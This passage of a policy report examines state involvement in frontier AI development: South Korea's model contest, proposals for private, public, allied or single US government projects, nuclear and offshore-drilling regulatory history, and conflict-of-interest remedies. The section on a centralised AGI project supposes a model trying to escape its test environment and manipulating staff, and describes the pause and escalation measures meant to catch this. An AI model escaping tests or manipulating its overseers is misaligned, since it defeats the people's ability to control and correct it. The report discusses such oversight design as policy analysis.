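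The ministry's power over contestants comes mainly from the chips, because six months' access to them is worth more than 1,300 times the maximum fine. It could make that access conditional on outside safety testing, and it already gives some credit for risk management. But it also has to show that the project is succeeding, which gives it a reason not to publicise a finalist's faults. The country's AI Safety Institute is not fully independent either, because it is part of a research institute that the ministry oversees.

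Bae has a more personal conflict, since he ran LG AI Research until he became minister in 2025. LG came first in January and survived in August with the lowest benchmark score. There is no public evidence that he helped LG, and Naver lost its place while a former Naver executive was the president's senior AI adviser. But the ministry checked members of the public for conflicts of interest before letting them award 10 of the 100 points. The result would be easier to trust if the ministry published the scores and explained what part, if any, Bae played in the decision.

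For now, the act's strictest safety duties probably don't apply to any of the contest models. At the rate calculated above, a team would need about three and a half years with its 1,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations. The frontier programme could get there quickly, and that much computing would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, or 4 per cent of its budget. According to 이, the programme will use equity investment, and the ministry will invite the two finalists to join first. By late September, the government had considered creating a special company for the programme but had not decided to do so. The ministry could therefore receive safety reports from a developer in which the state holds shares, about a model that its own minister has to defend in parliament.

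## Proposals for public or state-run frontier development

South Korea has considered creating a special company to build frontier AI with public money. Proposals for the United States, home of most leading developers, range from leaving both development and supervision to the private sector to merging all frontier work into one government project.

| Model | Who builds | Who owns the compute | Who oversees the builder |
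|---|---|---|---|
| Private governance | Private developers | Private companies | Private bodies licensed by the government |
| Public option | A public body, alongside private developers | The state owns its machines and companies own theirs | Ordinary regulators |
| Allied partnership | The US government, its allies and companies | The partners finance it together, on American soil | Mainly the US government, with national regulators and an international agency |
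| Single project | The US government and its contractors | The government controls it, though companies could still own some | A board with powers from Congress |

### Private supervisors

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private organisations do most of the supervision of frontier AI developers. A government commission would license organisations that had technical and legal expertise and were independent of the industry. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

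If a criminal used a certified developer's model to steal $50 million from a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal, but it could sue the developer only for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, whose victims can't sue the phone company. He also thinks juries would set poor safety standards if they did it case by case, after each accident. He estimates that victims receive only about half the money that American courts award for such harms.

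The phone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack. Fear of lawsuits might make the developer try harder to do this.

Ball wants several supervisors to compete, because a single regulator tends to make its rules more complex and costly over time. However, developers might choose the most lenient supervisor. Under his plan, the commission could withdraw the licence of a supervisor that ignored violations, but to detect those violations it would need much of the technical knowledge that the plan leaves to private bodies.

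### A public option at the frontier

Britain's AIRR and the Swiss Apertus models are already public options, though far from the frontier. A public option at the frontier would be very expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projects that a training run in 2030 could use 10²⁹ operations, about 200 times as many as Grok 4's training used. Such a run would need hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Reaching that scale by 2030 would require training compute to grow almost threefold a year from Grok 4's level, which is slower than the recent trend.

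A cheaper public model, a year or two behind the best, could still serve researchers and government offices. Like Apertus, it could also be a fallback if access to a better model ended. This would make the country less dependent on private frontier developers, but it would give the state no power over them and so would not make their models safer.

### An allied partnership

Belfield's own proposal combines four institutions. National laws would require a risk assessment before each very large training run, better security, reports on data-centre use and independent tests before release. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that countries enforced similar rules. A chip agreement would allow only countries with approved rules to import the best chips. The United States, its allies and leading companies could then train frontier models together.

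The partners would share the cost of computing clusters located in the United States and protected by American security agencies. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the other partners, whose main safeguard would be the right to leave. Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, which gave allies access according to their contributions. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending, and suggests starting with a pilot project.

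Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. He puts the national project first on security but last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. He considers private development the most feasible but ranks it last on legitimacy, security and safety. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says researchers have reached no consensus.

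The allied project comes last on feasibility, and its prospects look worse now than when Belfield wrote. Allies would have to pay for machines in the United States, which cut off foreign users of Fable 5 without warning in June 2026. They have some bargaining power because Dutch and Taiwanese companies dominate parts of the chip supply chain, but Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection by withholding those supplies. American chip policy has also moved away from the agreement he proposed. When the United States eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates in July, it cited help in a war, not the quality of Emirati AI regulation.

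### A single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to reduce the dangers if the US government takes direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether it should. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven safety features:

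1. Information escalation: technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increase training compute by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can also send emergency warnings and dissent without fear of retaliation.
2. Pause protocols: the project defines risks that must stop development, and both staff and leaders can order a halt.
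3. Board oversight: technical experts approve or reject major decisions about training and using models.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks whether the project's safety measures work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division: specialists track rival countries and plan for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. A verification project: researchers develop ways to check that countries are obeying an international agreement to limit AI.
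7. An automated research plan: the board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out the project's own research.

An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its test environment could stop the training run through one designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. A credible concern would reach the board a few hours later. Similarly, any Toyota factory worker can pull a cable to stop the production line.

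To restart, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

She suggests modelling appointments to the board on those of an existing nuclear safety board. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board could stop a training run. If permission to continue required four votes out of five, two members could block the president's most important technology project. Their power to do so would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss them.

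### Soft nationalisation

Washington isn't following any of these four models. Its behaviour better fits soft nationalisation, in which the state increases its control over privately owned developers through many separate measures. Private American companies lead in a technology that will affect military power, and the theory, which dates from 2024, is that the US government will tighten control as models improve because it is determined to keep its military lead. According to the theory, officials will prefer smaller measures for as long as those work, because a takeover would be expensive, provoke lawsuits and remove the competition that helped create the companies' lead.

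Each kind of measure has mild and severe versions. The government could begin by making companies report their large computing clusters, then require permits to use them, and finally allocate the chips itself. It could also take a minority stake in a company, then a golden share, and finally buy the whole company.

The term "soft nationalisation" can be too broad. If every inspection or government contract counted, the US government would have softly nationalised the airlines and drug companies long ago. The term is more useful when limited to cases where officials can overrule a developer on something central, such as who may use its model. The order against Fable 5 meets that test, but CAISI's testing by agreement does not.

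The Cairo Review expects control to grow in stages, with a takeover only if the first three fail or a crisis occurs.

| Stage | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Required reports, tests and disclosure of large clusters | Partial: five developers have agreed to tests, but no federal law requires them |
| Conditional permission | A government say over training runs, releases and users | Officials intervened in two releases in June; no permanent system has legal force |
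| Operational integration | Classified development, military dependence and government direction of computing capacity | Partial: agencies use frontier models in secret work, but there is no public sign that they direct a developer's capacity |
| Takeover | State ownership and control | Has not happened |

The table is more useful as a list of powers than as a timetable, because events haven't followed its order. Defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, two years before the US government restricted a release. Visibility has also become less compulsory. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

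The Cairo Review's article discusses the action against Fable 5, so it can't be credited with predicting that episode. It predicted that the dispute would strengthen the case for clearer powers and mandatory reporting, but no federal law with either had followed by early December. It also predicted that control would grow through improvised responses to crises, and the request to delay GPT-5.6 fits that prediction better.

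The Cairo Review article lists four developments that could lead to harsher measures: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a leap in capability that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The reported use of Anthropic's models in the Iran war suggests that some military dependence already exists. According to the article, though, developers are more likely to end up like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

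### Would state control improve security?

Security is a strong argument for state control because foreign intelligence services want to steal frontier models. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of protection. In 2024 no developer had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Resisting a determined state takes level 4 or 5. A government project could vet its staff, ban personal phones and require people to work in windowless secure rooms.

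Some excellent researchers would refuse to work in secret, and foreign researchers might not be eligible. Secrecy can also fail, as it did when Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

Merging developers wouldn't by itself make model theft less likely. If five companies each have 400 people who could steal their company's model, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent a year. If all 2,000 people move to a single project and can reach its one model, the chance is still 18 per cent, and the thief gets the best model in the country. Security improves only if the project vets people better or gives fewer of them access.

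The government could require both of these from private companies, and its intelligence agencies could help with the hardest threats. The highest levels of security probably require state involvement, but not state ownership.

### Would it slow the race?

A single project would end the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Companies find this difficult. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less cautious rival pulls ahead.

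A national project could worsen the race between countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors as low under a national project and high under private development. But they rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under private development, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier development.

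A government, unlike a company, can negotiate limits with China and offer inspections in return. That is the best reply to the fear of an international race, and Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project would prepare for such an agreement. But it works only if the government wants limits. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leaders who had won their budget by promising to race would find it hard to ask for a pause.

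A merger could also unintentionally slow American work. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, so eight months of reorganisation could erase that lead. People who want slower development might welcome the delay, but the politicians who voted for a race would not.

### Does public ownership make AI legitimate?

Frontier AI could change everyone's work and security, but voters can't remove the executives who build it. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues for confiscating the AI companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". He regards AI as a deeply dangerous business that is embedding itself in the security state. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the leading companies' shares, based on a milder version of the claim that AI belongs to the public.

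R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control, always in the name of goals such as safety, jobs or shared wealth. That pattern doesn't settle whether governments should control AI, because governments kept control of nuclear weapons and few people think that was a mistake.

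A better objection is that public ownership may give citizens very little say, as with the government's mostly passive stake in Intel. It makes development more legitimate only if elected representatives can question the managers and change what they do.

Foreigners would also have no vote over a developer owned by the US government. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, expects other countries to distrust a partly state-owned American developer the way the US government distrusts Huawei, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Belfield's partnership would partly address these concerns by including other democracies, but would still exclude most of the world.

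### Who would check the president?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", according to Crooks and Liars' *Trump 'Blindsided' AI Companies With Bizarre Plan To Take Ownership* (2026). He feared that America could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style system of social control. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under a national project as high. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals, though it deserves serious thought before anyone builds such a project.

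She replies that a handful of powerful companies already train the frontier models. Congress can also question government officials and refuse them money, but it doesn't control a private executive's budget. The November 2026 elections made that check more credible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and describes promises to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

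Secrecy could weaken Congress further. Belfield notes that the government hid much of the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

Private ownership also provides a check that a government project would lack. When the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for restricting the use of Claude, the company went to court and won part of its case. The head of a government laboratory who refused the same demand could expect to be fired. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might provide some of the same resistance, but she wants it to judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, so it could stop an unsafe training run but probably not the use of a reliable model for mass surveillance. On this point, the case against a single project is stronger than the case for it, at least until Congress creates an independent body with power over how the government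 uses the models.

### Legal routes to a takeover

A president can't nationalise a developer by order alone. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Congress could pass a law to take over a developer, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which normally means the market value. Courts would reject Ackerman's $20 as compensation unless they changed their interpretation of the Constitution. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and the $965 billion that Crooks and Liars gives for Anthropic in June, buying both companies would cost about $1.8 trillion. That is 68 times the total value of the deals on the Council on Foreign Relations' list of government stakes. Some of the money would go to the Gulf state funds that own shares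 in the two companies.

Belfield adds that AI prospects account for a large part of the value of America's biggest technology companies, so a seizure could bring down the whole stock market. The government would also need the researchers. It could buy a company's chips and model parameters, but it couldn't make the researchers stay without conscripting them.

The Defense Production Act lets the government control resources without owning them. The president can use it to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. For example, if a cloud company had 200,000 chips and the government claimed 150,000 for its own project, private developers would have to share the remaining 50,000. The cloud company would still own the chips and receive payment.

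Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government might use the act to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the law seems to allow this, but she says its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as a way to give government orders priority. He thinks it could speed up a government project but would be poorly suited to banning private ones.

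### What officials said in 2026

President Trump has talked about sharing in AI companies' success rather than running them. In June he said he would soon meet "all of the companies" to discuss giving the public a stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Crooks and Liars, citing the news site NOTUS, reports that the companies learned of the meeting from his public remarks, while Investor.bg reports that Trump said he had already discussed the idea with companies. Both accounts could be true, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had raised the idea the year before.

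A draft bill by US Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of emergency planning rather than an immediate policy.

Industry leaders have discussed a full takeover more openly. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he thought this was unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that the industry would invite nationalisation if it took people's office jobs while refusing to help the military.

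In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "I hope not" when asked whether the government should take stakes in major AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He preferred to enforce existing laws when products fail, and warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power. But in February his department had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which would let the government give orders to a private developer without owning it.

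## Separating the regulator from the owner, funder and customer

For twenty years, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from the industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs were incompatible in a single agency. Although they wrote as historians for the AEC's successor, they also credit the AEC with careful safety rules.

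### A reactor near Detroit

The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

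The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked its staff whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead passed a law in 1957 that gave the expert panel a permanent legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing for every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were part of a bill to insure reactor owners, which it badly wanted.

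### The cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the material in its core is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the core melts. The AEC had counted on a containment building to hold in the radioactivity if that system failed. In 1967 a task force concluded that a melted core could break out of the building. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

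The AEC had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but the work fell behind schedule, and the agency moved money from safety research to its favourite project, the fast breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

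The model differed from a real reactor in several ways, so the tests didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict how accidents would unfold. The results came while the agency was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor and utilities were demanding faster licences. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional committee. In June 1971 it issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished its study.

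News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the rules as vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The agency then held 135 days of hearings, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones, so the AEC's engineers may have been roughly right about the danger. But by then the agency had given people good reason to distrust its reassurances.

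The 1957 law did not prevent this secrecy because it covered the expert panel's reports on licence applications, not the results of experiments. A publication rule for AI testing would have the same gap if it covered only an agency's final report on a model.

### What the split of 1974 changed

Critics of nuclear power wanted to break up the AEC because they thought it was too lenient. Industry had also begun to see advantages in a split, and during the oil crisis Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and speed it up. The main sponsor of the bill to split the AEC, according to a memorandum to President Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), was Chet Holifield, who in 1956 had tried to make the AEC build six reactors itself.

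The Energy Reorganization Act gave the AEC's safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and promotion work to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The department, which runs the Genesis Mission, therefore inherited the AEC's research and promotion work.

The split gave the NRC final authority on safety. Its regulatory staff no longer worked under commissioners who also wanted reactors built, as the AEC's had. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credits the separation with making oversight credible, though this is the agency's own assessment. The NRC inherited the AEC's rules and unsolved problems, and in 1979 about half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced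 the flow to a trickle. The containment building held. A presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC.

People have since accused the NRC of being both too close to the industry and too hard on it. The best example of closeness is its handling of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which its own staff had wanted it shut for inspection. When the plant closed, workers found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

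The opposite complaint is that an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but never for reactors that nobody builds. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, reports that many observers see the AEC's abolition as a turning point for the industry. Dozens of reactors already on order opened over the next two decades, but utilities completed very few that they ordered after the split. The NRC's rules certainly added to costs, but they were not the only reason. Utilities cancelled many orders because costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, and in the 2010s companies chose not to build several reactors that the NRC had licensed.

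President Trump sided with the NRC's critics in May 2025. His Executive Order 14300 required the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and take account of the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. It also required the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had objected to the Detroit reactor, to the legal minimum. During the government shutdown that October, the NRC stopped normal operations but kept working on the order, according to a notice on its website. A second order gave the Energy Department the job of approving at least three experimental reactors outside its laboratories, so an agency that promotes nuclear power was again licensing reactors.

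### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, sold leases for offshore oil drilling, collected billions of dollars a year from the companies and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in its Denver office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had taken drugs and had sex with company employees. A later report described an inspector who examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

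On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Within weeks the interior secretary ordered the break-up of the agency that leased the seabed, enforced safety and collected the revenue. By October 2011 three separate bodies had taken over those jobs.

After the break-up, the people who inspected rigs no longer had a revenue target, but the leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary. A new agency also doesn't automatically get better inspectors, and in 2016 Congress's auditors found that the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The spill is imperfect evidence against combined roles, because the companies also made serious mistakes, and a well-run single agency might have caught some of them.

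### The OECD guidelines

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, applies the principle behind these break-ups more generally in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024. It advises governments to separate the ownership of companies from other functions that affect those companies, above all market regulation. Governments usually do this by giving the shares to a specialised ownership body and leaving regulation to a different agency. The guidelines aren't binding and mainly concern companies that a state controls. They would fit Saudi Arabia's Humain far better than the American government's one-tenth stake in Intel, but Saudi Arabia isn't an OECD member.

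The guidelines also call for competitive neutrality, which means that state ownership should neither help nor hurt a company. Suppose a state-owned developer can borrow $10 billion at 4 per cent because lenders expect the state to rescue it if it fails, while a private rival pays 7 per cent. The state-owned developer saves $300 million a year in interest without being any better at AI. A neutral government would charge it a fee to cancel out the saving, and would give both companies the same safety tests and deadlines for fixing faults.

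A neutral government could still regulate leniently, as long as it treated every developer the same way. Neutrality also suits public research poorly. Apertus, for example, exists because the Swiss state gave it computing time that no bank would have financed.

### Matching remedies to conflicts

Each conflict of roles in AI has a plausible remedy, and each remedy has a cost.

| Conflict | Example | Remedy | Main cost |
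|---|---|---|---|
| The state tests models that it uses, or whose developers it relies on | The NSA and CAISI in the United States, AISI in Britain | An evaluator with its own budget and a legal mandate | Less contact with the people who build models |
| The state regulates a company it partly owns | The Commerce Department and Intel | A passive fund without votes | No influence over the company |
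| A customer can punish a supplier | The Pentagon and Anthropic | Published reasons for exclusions | Delay, and clues for adversaries |
| The state gives compute to developers it judges | South Korea's science ministry | Fixed rules for access | Less freedom to change course |
| Officials join companies they have judged | CAISI and OpenAI | Limits on moves | Fewer experts willing to serve |

Funding is the smallest obstacle to a separate evaluator. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year, which is about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in an hour. Congress could raise the money through a levy on large developers, as it makes nuclear plants pay for most of the NRC's budget. The levy would have to be compulsory and fixed by law, because a developer that could withhold its contribution would have power over the evaluator.

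Expertise is harder to obtain. OpenAI sent specialists to help CAISI test GPT-5.6, and evaluators who refused such help might miss dangers that the model's builders could have pointed out. They could accept the help but keep developers out of choosing the tests and writing the report. Evaluators would also need their own computing time, as AISI has on Isambard-AI, or they would have to rely on developers' accounts of experiments they couldn't repeat. The 1950s warning about recruitment applies even more strongly to AI, because a good evaluator can earn several times as much at a developer.

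A passive fund goes further than the OECD guidelines, which recommend that the state be an active and informed owner that stays out of daily management. Giving up votes also makes other shareholders more powerful. If the state holds 10 per cent of a company without votes, a founder with 46 per cent of the shares controls 51 per cent of the votes. This is a loss for anyone who hoped public ownership would restrain founders, but it seems worth accepting when the same government regulates the company, since the state can restrain a founder through laws that apply to every developer.

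### Reasons and access rules

Published reasons would have helped in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A rule could require an agency to give a supplier its evidence, wait for a reply and publish an unclassified summary before an exclusion takes effect. In an emergency the agency could act first and publish within, say, two weeks. Officials would sometimes have to leave out the most important evidence, because describing a flaw in a military system would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. They might also learn to write bland reasons that survive in court, but a judge could still compare those reasons with an official's angry posts. A separate rule should stop the same official from both negotiating a supplier's contract and assessing its risk, as Emil Michael did.

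The government could apply the same discipline to its framework for vetting new models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest developers, reviewed a draft in July 2026 and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Consulting them was sensible, since they know the technology. But the public can't read the draft, whereas American agencies normally publish proposed rules for public comment. Fortune also reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

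A government that allocates public compute could publish its criteria and scores, and commit the chips for a project's full length. An official then couldn't shorten an award because a developer had reported an embarrassing fault. This matters most when the award is large. Six months of chips for one South Korean team are worth about $30 million, while a small British company can get 20,000 chip-hours, worth about $40,000 at $2 an hour.

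Fixed rules make it harder to move chips to a better project halfway through. They also stop officials from informally threatening to withhold chips. Officials could use that threat to enforce safety, but they could just as easily use it to punish a favourite's rival or silence a critic.

### Moves between government and developers

In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the board of its non-profit foundation, which chooses the company's directors. He had worked at OpenAI before joining the government, where he led AI safety work at CAISI and designed tests of the leading developers' models. Financial News (2026) reports suspicions that companies recruit such people to influence regulation. The appointment could also make OpenAI safer, because Christiano understands the dangers and now has some power over the company.

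Three months earlier OpenAI had recruited Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, to run a policy team, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026). Before OpenAI hired him, Ball had published a plan for private supervisors that would have shielded developers from many lawsuits. The job can't have shaped that plan, but other officials may notice which ideas lead to good jobs. Anthropic also added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.

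The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, has counted 98 former senior members of the Biden administration at companies in the AI industry (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, last updated in September). The number is hard to interpret because it includes people at Amazon and Meta, which do much besides AI, and because, as Beaty acknowledges, the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. A list limited to people who had tested a developer's models or approved its contracts would be shorter but more worrying.

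AI companies and their investors can also influence government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, brought in staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that they pushed for policies Anthropic supported. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Anthropic had only just been founded and sold no products at the time. People who worry about AI risk might also support the same policies whoever paid for their research.

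American law already bars former officials from ever representing a company before the government on a specific contract or case they handled themselves, and generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. Serving officials must stay out of decisions about a company with which they are discussing a job. But an evaluator can still leave CAISI and join a developer immediately, provided someone else does the lobbying.

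A one-year wait for anyone who tests models or helps decide on their release would close much of this gap. It would be fairer if the government paid them during the wait. If ten evaluators left in a year and each received $200,000, this would cost $2 million, or about 13 per cent of CAISI's budget. An unpaid wait would cost the agency nothing directly, but would discourage people from joining. The government already struggles to keep them, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed several technology advisers who left that summer.

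The rule should be narrow. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers have been hiring from American intelligence agencies because foreign spies are trying to steal their models. A former CIA officer who has never evaluated a model can help protect one with little conflict of interest, and the government wants developers to have better security. A general ban would keep such people out and protect model testing little better than a narrow rule would.

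### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Private examiners avoid many of the government's conflicts of interest because they don't own shares for the state or buy models for its army. Their main conflict is that the company they examine also pays them, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI auditors would need similar rules, and the government would again need experts of its own to oversee them.

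An audit's value also depends on the standard it applies. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. The White House accord of September 2026 is 308 words long and relies heavily on companies' internal teams, according to Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He also said new generations of models now arrive within weeks. A developer that releases a model every eight weeks would release about six between yearly audits.

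Illinois has chosen to require audits by law. Unlike a voluntary accord, a law can stop a developer from cancelling an inconvenient audit. But required audits achieve little unless the law also keeps the developer from choosing a lenient auditor and gives someone the power to act on a bad report. A state law is also limited because the most sensitive tests may need secret information that only federal agencies hold.

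Embedded evaluators work inside a developer throughout the year, so they can follow a model from training to release. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The NRC has long had a close equivalent in the resident inspectors it keeps at nuclear power plants. It limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't grow too loyal to the people they inspect.

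Resident inspectors are backed by a regulator, though, and the plant's owner can't remove them. An evaluator invited by a developer has much less protection. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and complained that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. That is their account of an employment dispute, but an embedded evaluator would be even easier to remove if the developer could end the contract at will. A contract could require a long notice period and let evaluators report a serious danger directly to the government. The developer would lose some control over its secrets and, with more outsiders in the building, have more people to protect from foreign spies.
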